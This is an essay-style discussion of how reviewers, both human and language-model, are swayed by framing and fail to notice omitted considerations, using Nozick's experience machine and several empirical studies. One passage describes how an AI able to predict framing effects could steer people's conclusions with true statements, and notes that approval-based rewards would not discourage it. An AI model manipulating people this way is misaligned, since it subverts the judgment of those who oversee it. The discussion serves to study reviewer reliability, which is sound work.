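An author could take almost any row and write five steps that a careful reviewer would approve. She could argue from the 84% that reality matters a great deal, or from the 32% that it matters little once one's family has gone. The rows are consistent with people giving some weight to pleasure, the people they know, the life they have and reality. If so, step 5 may survive in a weak form, because reality seems to count for something. But the 84% refusal rate for Nozick's machine is poor evidence of how much it counts.

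### Framing effects among philosophers

Philosophers often reply that students are easier to mislead than experts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the burden of proof on anyone who defends this reply, partly for the democratic reason that a group claiming privileged status should always carry it. Placing the burden there is itself a choice of default, but there is also experimental evidence against the reply. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the experience machine thought experiment and were only slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others ignored parts of the story or added to it. One philosopher said he couldn't ignore his dependents, although he was supposed to set them aside.

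The best-known experiments on expertise used moral dilemmas. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read hypothetical cases affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. Their second experiment, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested the obvious response that real specialists would do better if they took their time. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, almost all with doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

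Some participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people unless the authorities acted. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programs described by the number of deaths, so Program A meant 600 people would die. A parallel story replaced the disease with a nuclear accident. In whichever story they read first, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and 32% chose it when the wording was about lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

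The order of cases also mattered. In one case, you can save five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In another, you can save them by pushing a hiker into its path. Among all participants who saw this pair, 24% gave the two acts the same moral rating when the switch came first, compared with 45% when the push came first. The effect was no smaller among ethics specialists or among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion.

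Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and told them to consider arguments on both sides and "different ways of describing the case". These participants took about twice as long as the others on the boxcar cases, but framing and order affected their answers just as much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman said this surprised them.

Philosophers' views on general principles were harder to shift than their verdicts on cases. In 2012, the order of the cases had affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In 2015, the order had no detectable influence on philosophers' answers to this question. But the choice of cases did affect their view of another principle. Among philosophers who had read about dropping a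 person through a trapdoor with a lever, 32% said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming someone less personally, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing the hiker by hand. An author who introduces a principle with one vivid example may therefore affect how an expert reader judges that principle.

### Framing effects in language models

If the reviewer is a language model, the effect of rewording is easy to test, because the experimenter can ask it the same question many times. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. Eric Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, the researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to 285 Americans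 and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

On the moral dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did. That could be a consistent moral view, since some philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it. But the models also tended to answer "no" however the experimenters worded the question, which no moral view can justify. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" has recommended staying and then recommended leaving. If it gives reasons, a reviewer who sees only one answer may find nothing wrong with them.

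A further study with 474 people and logically equivalent rewordings gave the same pattern, as did one using everyday dilemmas from Reddit. People's answers stayed fairly stable. The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The one its developers had adapted for use as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without that training did not, nor did one that researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier concluded that training a chatbot on what people consider good behaviour had produced the biases.

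In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They argued that earlier conclusions about the moral preferences of language models could not stand, because the way experimenters presented the options had distorted the results.

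The models that Cheung and colleagues tested are old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones are more consistent in some respects. Frontier models now give nearly the same rating on a scale when experimenters vary the form of a moral question. Yes-or-no questions still distort the answers of the Claude models, which tend to answer "no" and to choose whichever option comes last. GPT-5.5 and Gemini show almost no such distortion, and letting a model reason for longer reduces it. These results are encouraging for short questions, but they don't show whether a model would reach the same conclusion in a long argument if someone changed the argument's concepts or test cases.

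### When the author can predict the answer

So far the frames have come from experimenters who wanted to find out how wording affects people. An author might instead know the effect in advance and use it. Joe Carlsmith raises this possibility in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, while discussing how an advanced AI could avoid manipulating people. The AI could ask people whether they would object to some way of influencing them, but it may be able to predict that they will give answer A if it presents the question in manner X and answer B if it presents it in manner Y. It would then be choosing their answer when it chose how to present the question.

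Even a human adviser who had read Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results could steer a committee of philosophers toward the gamble by describing the programs in terms of deaths. Every sentence of the advice could be true and every inference valid. An AI that had learned from many readers' reactions could do the same with far subtler framing, and rewarding it for steps that reviewers approve would not discourage this.

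An honest AI faces this difficulty too, because it also has to present the question in some way. It could give both presentations and say that readers tend to answer them differently, which would at least let readers ask why. As with a suppressed objection, the finished argument doesn't show whether the author knew of a presentation that would have led to a different answer, but a reviewer can try some other presentations herself.

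### Asking the question again

To check for a framing effect, the reviewer first states the issue without the author's story. For the experience machine, the issue is whether anything besides experience contributes to how well a person's life goes for her. The reviewer then writes several forms of the question, some as neutral as she can make them and some that reverse one of the author's choices:

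- You have always lived in the machine. Would you leave it?
- Two lives feel exactly the same from the inside, but one takes place in a machine. Is either better for the person who lives it, or are they equally good?
- What reason is there to believe that something a person never experiences can benefit her?
- Which matters more to people who refuse the machine: contact with reality, the people they know, or keeping the life they have?

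The opening question reverses the default. The comparison of two lives has no default and includes the answer that Rowland's survey left out. The philosopher Roger Crisp proposed a similar comparison in 2006. The request for a reason moves the burden of proof to Nozick's side. The final question adds rival explanations.

Next, the reviewer gives each question to a different person, or to a model in a fresh session, and asks for the best argument and a conclusion with a degree of confidence. None of them should see the original argument; they need to build their own because a new question may call for different premises. For example, an author who starts from the two matching lives doesn't need step 2, and one who has to show how an unexperienced fact could benefit someone can't begin with a survey.

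Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are a reason to give each form of a question to different people. Telling participants to imagine other descriptions did not reduce the framing effect. When participants had already seen a similar story in the opposite wording, the share choosing the gamble on the second story moved closer to 50%, so the first story influenced the second answer. If one person answers every form, she may try to be consistent with her first answer, and the reviewer will underestimate the difference between the forms.

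Finally, the reviewer compares the conclusions. If they agree, she has some reason to think that the author's framing did not decide the answer. If they differ, she looks for the feature of the question that made the difference. For the experience machine, the surveys suggest that comparing two lives would support a modest claim that reality counts for something, and that the question about leaving would support this claim less clearly. A reviewer who found this would ask the author to weaken the conclusion or justify her choice of question.

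Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a version of this check for status quo bias in a 2006 paper on human enhancement. Their reversal test applies when someone objects to changing a quantity, such as average human intelligence. If a critic thinks raising it would have bad consequences overall, the critic is asked whether lowering it would too. A critic who says yes is claiming that the present level is better than anything higher or lower. Bostrom and Ord put the burden on the critic to explain why, and suspect status quo bias if there is no good explanation.

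The critic may have a good reason to prefer the current quantity. Changing it in either direction might cause harm, or people might have adjusted it carefully in the past. The reversal test requires the critic to defend a previously unstated preference for the present, but it doesn't show that the critic is wrong or which direction would be an improvement.

The test needs a quantity that can go up or down, whereas Nozick offers a choice between two conditions. A reviewer could adapt his question by asking what share of a life is best spent in the machine. If people who spend none, half and all of their lives there each think their own share is best, their present situations are probably influencing their answers.

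### When the answer ought to change

Some philosophers will object, correctly, that no frame is neutral. Comparing two matching lives sets neither as the default, but making them equally pleasant draws attention to the only remaining difference between them. The comparison also assumes that one can rank lives by how good they are for the people living them. The check can still work if the questions slant in different directions. If one question favours staying in reality, another favours staying in the machine, and both lead to the same conclusion, neither slant explains the agreement.

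Agreement is weaker evidence when all the questions share an assumption. Every survey in the table asks what someone would or should choose, so none could reveal a mistake in step 4, which says that what people value is evidence of what is good for them. A reviewer can add a question about that, but she may not think of every assumption.

Another objection is that a change of wording should sometimes change the answer. David Mandel argued in 2014 that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the safe program is better in the first wording than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the same words should then have had the same effect in the second story, and that experts should have known that the numbers were exact. They allowed that some other rational explanation might work.

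Changing the experience machine can matter just as much. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53% when they replaced the machine with a pill. But someone who takes the pill still sees the real world and only feels better about it. A person can therefore consistently refuse the machine and accept the pill, and may care about reality for exactly the reason Nozick gave.

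So when two conclusions differ, the reviewer has reason to investigate the argument but not to reject it. If the two questions are logically equivalent, like those about leaving the meeting and staying in it, at least one answer must be wrong. If the new question changes something relevant, both answers may be right, and the reviewer should check that the author applies her conclusion only to the question she asked.

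The hardest cases are those where people disagree about whether the change is relevant. In De Brigard's explanation, attachment to one's present life is a distortion. But someone who has spent forty years on her projects and friendships might reasonably think that continuing them is part of what makes her life go well. If she is right, entering the machine and leaving it are different choices, and she can refuse both without making a mistake. Deciding whether she is right requires a view about well-being, which is what the dispute was about. A reviewer can't settle this by rewording the question again, but can ask the author to state, as a separate step, whether attachment to one's present life counts and why. Other reviewers can then judge that step like any other.

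## Can a reviewer notice that a consideration is missing?

A reader in 1980 could have approved step 3 of the experience machine argument without considering that people may refuse because they prefer the life they already have. One such case doesn't show how often reviewers miss things. Experimenters measure that with planted omissions. They remove something from a text or list they believe to be complete and see whether a reader notices. They also need to show readers some complete texts, because a reader who always answers "something is missing" would catch every omission. The false alarm rate is the share of complete texts that a reader wrongly flags.

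### Readers of a shortened list

Engineers use fault trees to sort the ways a system can fail. The failure is at the top, and each main branch below it is a type of cause. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew several trees for "a car fails to start", each with four to eight branches, and studied how the differences affected people's estimates of what was likely to go wrong.

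Leaving out a branch should change such estimates a lot. Suppose a reader thinks the battery causes a quarter of starting failures in cars. If her tree has no branch for the battery, she should say that at least a quarter of failures have causes the tree doesn't show. *Fault Trees* reports that people adjusted their estimates very little and were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Cars are familiar, so ignorance probably doesn't fully explain this. The readers probably thought about the causes in front of them and didn't search their memories for others.

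Participants judged a branch of the tree more important when Fischhoff and colleagues presented it as two separate branches, although adding more detail to the tree had little effect. Someone writing a philosophical argument can likewise leave out an objection or present one supporting consideration as two.

### Readers who know they have heard one side

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) told people exactly what they had not seen. This ruled out the explanation that they had assumed the material was complete, as people who read a shortened fault tree may have done.

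In the experiment, 137 students read six short legal cases, including two disputes over child custody. One group, the jurors, read neutral background and the arguments for both sides, and then voted. The other students read the background to all six cases, but saw only the plaintiff's arguments in two, only the defendant's in two, and no arguments in the other two. Everyone predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The instructions for each case reminded the second group that the jurors had more information.

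The missing arguments were easy to guess. They were not ingenious and added no facts to the background. For example, a student who read that a father could provide for his child because he had more money could expect the mother to reply that she had more time.

| What the student read | Average prediction of votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Average error, as a share of the jury |
|---|---|---|
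| Background only | 10.3 | 21% |
| Background and plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 22% |
| Background and defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 18% |
| Background and both sides | 11.3 | 18% |

Predictions leaned toward whichever side the student had read. Each student also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Those who had read one side gave slightly narrower ranges than the jurors, averaging 10.4 votes across compared with 11.1, though they should have given wider ones because they had more to be unsure about. In a second experiment, 54 students all read both sides, and those who voted gave ranges of the same width as those who didn't, so voting did not explain the jurors' wider ranges.

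The difference of 2.8 votes between the two one-sided conditions is modest, and reading only one side didn't always make predictions worse. The jurors overestimated the plaintiff's support by 9 percentage points on average, while students who had read only the defendant's arguments were almost exactly right on average, because two errors cancelled out. But the bias was largest in cases where both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, as they do in many disputed questions in philosophy.

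The experimenters told these students that arguments had been left out, so the students only had to allow for the omission, not detect it. They still allowed too little for it. People neglected the missing arguments much less when Brenner and colleagues required them to judge how strong the other side was compared with the side they had read.

### Models that have the original text

A simple program can compare two files and print the lines missing from one of them. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found in *AbsenceBench* that language models were surprisingly bad at this. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then gave a model both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing.

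They scored the answers with F1, a measure that is high only when a model names most of the missing lines and few others, so a model that copied out the whole poem would get a low score. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences but 30.9% on code. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%.

For comparison, the researchers gave three of the models poems and code into which they had inserted lines about Harry Potter. The models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Performance on omissions was 56.9% lower on average. Part of this difference may come from the choice of insertions. A sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a nineteenth-century poem, so a line by the same poet would have made a fairer comparison.

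Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, which these models use to relate one part of a text to another. Each piece of text has a key, and the model selects where to attend by comparing the available keys with a query, which represents the information needed at that point. A deleted line has no key in the shortened version, so the model has nothing to attend to at the gap. To test this, the researchers put a marker wherever they had deleted a line, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. The result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the markers also showed how many lines were missing and where, which would help any reader.

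Longer reasoning produced a gain of only 7.9%, and it took about 8,000 extra tokens (word fragments), more than the combined length of the average task. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is discouraging for anyone reviewing a long argument with a single gap, but the effect may be specific to copying, because a model that finds the first of several consecutive missing lines can continue reciting the rest.

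The models tested in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* are old by the standards of 2026. The leaderboard on the project's website still has Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the top four, so it can't show whether later models have improved. Two studies from August 2026 used newer models and harder tasks.

### Medical notes with one fact removed

Some doctors now use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. In three earlier audits, human checkers found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. Checking every note by hand is expensive, so developers use a second language model as a reviewer, which reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such reviewers can find omissions.

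They first needed complete notes. They couldn't use clinicians' existing notes, because all 98 that they checked differed from the transcript in some important way. So they had a model list the facts that each transcript established, had other models audit the list, and repaired the note until it contained the listed facts. Then they removed one fact and asked a panel of models to confirm that it was gone and that the note still read naturally. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed. The others often failed because the note mentioned the fact somewhere else.

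This produced 500 pairs of notes, each with a flawed version and a repaired one. The flawed note lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained something added or altered in the other 202.

The researchers then built eight versions of the reviewer by varying three choices. They told it to check either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. They asked for either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and they asked either once or eight times. They then measured how often each version rated the flawed note below its repaired copy, counting a tie as half a success, so that guessing would give 0.50. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

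Even that result overstates how useful the reviewers would be, since nobody checking a real note has a complete copy to compare it with. On single notes, the yes-or-no reviewers told to look for omissions flagged about 42% of the incomplete notes at best, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones. The versions that gave scores flagged fewer notes and caught almost none of the incomplete ones.

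### Attempts to improve the reviewer

Asking about omissions, changing the form of the answer, and asking eight times all helped a little when the reviewer had both notes, but none of them produced a reviewer that worked on single notes. Fox and colleagues also changed the instructions of a reviewer already in commercial use, which included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting this line did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, from 13.1% with the line deleted, but false alarms stayed at 12.1%, above the 10% that the researchers considered usable.

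The researchers next used a program that rewrites a reviewer's instructions after examining its mistakes. The rewritten instructions seemed to work better on the notes used to choose them, but the gains disappeared on new notes. One set of instructions from an early search told the reviewer to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each in the note. It seemed to fail too, but the researchers then noticed that their settings left the model no room to write out its reasoning. When they allowed more room, the reviewer with these instructions was the most sensitive in the study.

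They had separately designed a procedure in several stages around the same idea. It works as follows:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second stage removes weak or repeated items and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the rest.
3. The reviewer answers, for each fact, whether the note contains it.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

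| Reviewer | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Commercial reviewer told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| List and check, in stages | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check, in one set of instructions | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first two reviewers in the table were also told to look for omissions. Listing and checking clearly does better, though both versions still miss most incomplete notes. The staged version also names the missing fact, so a doctor can look for the penicillin allergy instead of rereading the whole note.

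A list of facts helped the reviewer notice omissions, but requiring a separate answer for each fact helped more. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary reviewer that could compare the two versions scored 0.57 for omissions. It scored 0.63 with the list in its instructions, and a reviewer that had to answer separately for each listed fact scored 0.79. Extra reasoning time raised the ordinary reviewer's score to 0.67 without the list and 0.70 with it.

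How the system combined the answers also mattered. On average, the reviewer found 95.3% of the listed facts in complete notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average, so a cut-off based on the average caught only 7.6% of incomplete notes at a 2.1% false alarm rate. Using the same answers to flag every note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false alarm rate. Multiplying or averaging the scores for many steps of an argument can hide a serious fault in the same way.

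Neither method could reliably detect that a fact was missing from one section of a note if another section still mentioned it. When a doctor's findings no longer appeared under "examination" but a sentence in the diagnosis still referred to them, the staged method flagged the omission in none of 57 attempts. The one-step method flagged four, a rate close to its false alarm rate.

The success is also suspect because the researchers created the omissions by listing facts and removing one, and their best methods also work by listing facts. They acknowledge this, but point out that a crude fact-checking method with different instructions and a different model making the list ranked the pairs of notes about as well. A physician who didn't know which reviewer had said what also sided with the staged method in all ten disagreements the team selected, but ten is a small sample and the physician was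 one of the paper's authors.

On 261 notes from commercial products, the staged method flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier check had confirmed no error. The one-step method flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, because the earlier check could have missed something. Either way, a false alarm rate measured on repaired notes does not reliably predict the rate on ordinary notes.

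### Reviewers who add too much

Chen and colleagues, who proved that reviewers with limited questions can't certify a list as complete, also measured how often reviewers find gaps in practice. They used WordNet to compile 240 lists of words that share a meaning. They gave a model each list in three forms: unchanged, with two wrong words added, and with two correct words removed. For each form, they asked the model which words it would remove and which it would add.

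| Size of model | Wrong words caught | Missing words found | Words added to an unchanged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 14 billion parameters | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| 72 billion parameters | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught planted extra words about six or seven times as often as planted omissions. The largest model found many more of the missing words, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions to each list that needed none. A few of these additions may have been right, because WordNet lacks some synonyms. Still, a reviewer who suggests enough words will sometimes include the missing one by luck.

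To rule out the vagueness of word meanings, the team wrote a version with exact rules, such as "contains a double letter". The reviewer saw 15 words, a rule, and a list of the words that supposedly satisfied it, so it could find an omission just by checking each of the 15 words. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the planted extras and 64% of the planted omissions, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct lists and additions to 54% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for extras and 9 for omissions, and the figure for omissions was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On the word-meaning lists, the corrected figure for omissions was negative.

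The subtraction may be too severe. A reviewer gets credit for an omission only if it names the missing word, but any addition to a correct list counts as a false alarm. So a negative figure doesn't mean that the reviewer's suggestions were worse than random words. But someone who doesn't know whether a list is complete would learn little from the fact that the reviewer suggested additions.

### Evidence that omissions are not always harder

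Omissions aren't always harder for people to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted factual errors.

This result is hard to compare with the results for models, because the physicians had a different task and did not have the source document. The comparison with fault trees is also uncertain. One possible explanation is that physicians who have answered many similar messages expect certain things in a reply, such as advice on when to seek urgent help, and notice when they are missing. A philosopher who has read a lot about well-being may have similar expectations about arguments on that subject, but would have few about a question that nobody has discussed before.

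The difficulty also depends on which model does the reviewing. Fox and colleagues repeated two of their eight designs with a Gemini model. In one of them, it flagged about 20% of incomplete notes and at most 3.6% of complete ones, without being given a list of facts. It was still much better at detecting added or altered content, scoring at least 0.95 in both designs, compared with 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. Unlike the first model, it also had some room to reason.

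Reasoning can help even more when a simple rule defines the complete set. In an experiment without planted errors, Chen and colleagues compared how well a model judged single words against a rule with how well it listed every word that satisfied the rule. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.93 for judging and 0.67 for listing. With reasoning on, it scored 0.98 on both, probably because it could go through the words one at a time before answering. Reasoning also nearly closed Claude Opus 4.8's gap, which was smaller to begin with.

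The improvement was less reliable when the models had to write tests for computer programs. The programs were specified in ordinary language, and no rule generated the full set of acceptable ones. Reasoning cut Opus's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 and did not help GPT-5.1. The models were trying to write a complete set, not reviewing someone else's, but a reviewer also has to think of a missing item in order to name it, so the same limit probably applies.

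### Reviewing without a source text

Most of the tests on models gave the reviewer a reference to check for gaps against. AbsenceBench supplied the original poem, and Fox and colleagues supplied a transcript. The WordNet reviewers had no such reference, but the experimenters could score their answers against WordNet's own lists. Nobody has a complete list of the considerations that bear on whether anything besides experience matters to well-being, so we can't use the percentages from these studies to estimate how many important omissions a reviewer of Nozick's argument would catch.

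The difference between open and closed questions probably does carry over. If someone asks a reviewer whether Nozick's argument leaves anything out, she can truthfully answer yes, but she could say the same of a much better argument. Fox and colleagues' results suggest asking about one consideration at a time:

- Does the text consider whether people refuse because they prefer the life they already have?
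- Does it consider whether they would refuse a machine that their family and friends had also entered?

A reviewer can answer each of these by looking, and the answer to both is no for the five steps as written.

A closed question can still mislead if the text mentions the consideration in one place and ignores it where it matters. Suppose the author remarks in her introduction that people are attached to familiar things, but leaves step 3 unchanged. Her text would pass a check for whether it mentions the idea. The medical reviewers failed on cases like this, so it is safer to ask whether the text deals with the consideration at the step it affects.

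Someone also has to decide which omissions are serious. When the staged method for medical notes flagged missing facts of moderate importance as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of incomplete notes but also flagged 35.7% of complete ones. Two models rating the importance of each medical fact agreed barely more often than chance would predict until the researchers gave them written criteria. Philosophers would find such criteria harder to write, because people who disagree about well-being also tend to disagree about which points are central.

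Brenner and colleagues' remedy is easier to apply, since it doesn't require a list. A reviewer who has just approved Nozick's five steps can ask how strong the best case for the experience-only view is compared with Nozick's. This may make her less confident, even if she can't think of a particular objection. But the students in that experiment knew who the other party was and could guess what it would say. In philosophy, the missing consideration may belong to a position the reviewer has never heard of, and if she has only a general sense that the other side has a case, she can't tell the author what to add.

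To name specific gaps, the reviewer needs a list of considerations before the checking starts. Asking a model for one several times may not be enough. When Chen and colleagues asked the same model ten times to list an acceptable set, its combined answers contained at most 55% of the set. The models in that experiment answered without reasoning first, so newer ones might do better. Whoever writes the list should also do so without using the argument. In the staged method, the model that listed the medical facts never saw the note, so omissions from the note couldn't carry over to the list. A philosopher who writes her list while reading Nozick's five steps may include only the considerations he has led her to think about.

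## Does generating considerations independently show what was left out?

A reviewer can get a list of considerations that the author hasn't influenced by having several people or models independently list what bears on the question before they see the author's argument. She then checks the text against their combined list. She can also use the overlap between the lists to roughly estimate how many considerations nobody listed.

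### The procedure

1. The reviewer states the question neutrally, without the author's story or preferred terms.
2. Several generators, who may be people or models, list considerations on every side. Each works alone, without seeing the argument or anyone else's list.
3. The reviewer merges items that make the same point in different words and records who listed each one.
4. For each item, the reviewer checks whether the author deals with it at the step it affects.
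5. The author responds to every gap, either by answering the consideration in the text or by explaining why it doesn't matter.
6. Someone other than the author judges those explanations.

Asking for a list of considerations instead of an essay helps show what was left out. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written criteria that a good analysis should meet. Three leading models' free-form answers to 100 dilemmas scored between 68% and 72% on these criteria. When the same models wrote their own lists of criteria, the lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria. An essay writer leaves out points that don't suit the answer she is developing, but someone making a list has less reason to. Still, a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81%, so either many of the philosophers' criteria were easy to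 guess or the automated judge that matched the lists was lenient.

In step 4, the reviewer asks about each item separately because a general request to look for omissions works badly, as Fox and colleagues found with medical notes. In step 5, the author may dismiss a consideration, since some will be irrelevant. But she has an interest in dismissing any that would force her to rewrite the argument, so someone else has to decide whether her reasons are good enough. The person who proposed the item isn't an ideal judge either, because she may be attached to it.

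### Two lists for the experience machine

Suppose Maya and Tom work separately on whether anything besides experience matters to well-being. Maya lists 12 considerations and Tom lists 10. After the reviewer merges duplicates, six appear on both lists.

| Consideration | Listed by | In the five steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Most people say they would refuse a perfect experience machine | Both | Yes, step 2 |
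| People may refuse because they prefer the life they already have | Both | No |
| People may refuse because they fear the machine will fail | Both | No |
| People seem to value friendship and knowledge for their own sake | Both | No |
| Friendship and knowledge usually bring pleasure, which may be why people value them | Both | No |
| Someone whose friends secretly despise him seems worse off, even if he never finds out | Both | No |
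| People may refuse because others depend on them | Maya | No |
| What people want and what benefits them can differ | Maya | Partly, step 4 |
| It is hard to see how a fact that never affects someone's experience could benefit her | Maya | No |
| One principle explains well-being more simply than a list of goods | Maya | No |
| Evolution may have made people want contact with reality because it helped them survive | Maya | No |
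| Reality has usually been the way to get pleasure, so people may want it out of habit | Maya | No |
| For many animals, well-being seems to depend on experience alone | Tom | No |
| Enjoying another person's suffering does not clearly make a life better | Tom | No |
| Relationships inside a shared virtual world might be real ones | Tom | No |
| Some Buddhist traditions regard attachment to pleasant experience as a source of suffering | Tom | No |

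The five steps leave out 14 of the 16 considerations. Several of the omitted ones weaken step 3 by offering other explanations for the refusals. Others bear directly on the conclusion, and some of those support Nozick. For example, the man whose friends despise him is arguably a better example than the machine, because readers don't have to imagine electrodes or wonder whether the equipment will break down. A reviewer who looked only for objections would have missed this example because it helps Nozick's case.

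The author might dismiss the fear of a breakdown because Nozick's machine never fails. Whoever judges this dismissal should reject it, because although the story's terms make the fear unreasonable, step 2 relies on what people actually say, and many respondents ignore those terms. The author could more fairly dismiss the point about animals by arguing that different things may be good for different kinds of creatures.

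It would be hard to find a Maya and a Tom for this example, because most philosophers already know Nozick's argument, and any large language model trained on ordinary philosophical writing will have been trained on discussions of it. Their lists could reflect that earlier exposure even if nobody showed them the argument that day. The procedure works better for a new argument.

### Estimating what both lists missed

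Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 60% of that batch carry marks, the ecologists infer that they marked about 60% of the fish in the lake. Software engineers adopted the method in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, to estimate how many faults remain in a program after several inspectors have read it. Each inspector's list of faults serves as a catch.

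If two lists have n₁ and n₂ items, and m items appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Six of Tom's ten considerations were also on Maya's list. If Tom was no more likely to think of the considerations on Maya's list than any others, this suggests that she found about 60% of them all. Her 12 would then be 60% of 20, the same total the formula gives (12 × 10 / 6). Together they listed 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different considerations, so about four would be on neither list.

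With lists this short, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. If 20 considerations exist and the lists are independent, they will share between four and eight considerations about 98% of the time. Sharing four would give an estimate of 30, and sharing eight would give 15.

The estimate depends just as much on which items the reviewer counts as duplicates. Suppose Maya wrote that people prefer the life they have, and Tom wrote that people exaggerate the pain of starting again. One reviewer would merge these and another would keep them apart. If a strict reviewer splits two of the six shared items, four remain in common. The estimated total rises from 20 to 30, and the number missed from 4 to 12, although what Maya and Tom wrote hasn't changed. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had two people judge whether 100 pairs of arguments from public debates made the same point.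 On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.61 with four degrees of similarity to choose from, and 0.80 when the researchers reduced these to two. That is good agreement for this kind of task, but a few disputed pairs are enough to change the estimate.

With more lists, a reviewer can estimate how many considerations are still missing. The statistician Anne Chao showed in 1984 how to estimate a minimum from the items that turn up only once or twice. If f₁ considerations appear exactly once and f₂ appear exactly twice, at least about f₁² / 2f₂ remain unseen. If eight appear once and four appear twice, that is 64 / 8 = 8. The reasoning is that if many items have turned up only once, further searching will probably produce others. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies this method to samples from language models, and notes that the result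 covers only what the chosen sampling process could eventually produce. It also mentions the risk that an unseen item has an unexpectedly large effect. A reviewer who knows how many considerations are missing still doesn't know whether they are trivial or fatal to the argument.

### When both people overlook the same things

Suppose that 20 considerations exist, but Maya and Tom studied in the same department and there are seven that neither would ever think of. They are in effect choosing from the other 13, and lists of 12 and 10 chosen at random from 13 will usually have about nine items in common. The estimate is then

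N = 12 × 10 / 9 = 13.3

They have listed 12 + 10 − 9 = 13 different considerations. The reviewer concludes that the combined list is practically complete, although it is missing more than a third of the considerations. Independent lists drawn from all 20 would share nine or more items only about 1% of the time, but the reviewer can't tell that anything is wrong because she doesn't know there are 20.

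This can happen even without identical training, because some considerations are more obvious than others and two strangers will both list them. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts capture-recapture methods by whether they allow for differences between testers, between bugs, or both. The formula above allows for one tester being better than another, but assumes that each tester is equally likely to find every bug. When some bugs are easier to find, the testers' reports overlap more than they would under that assumption, so the estimate is too low.

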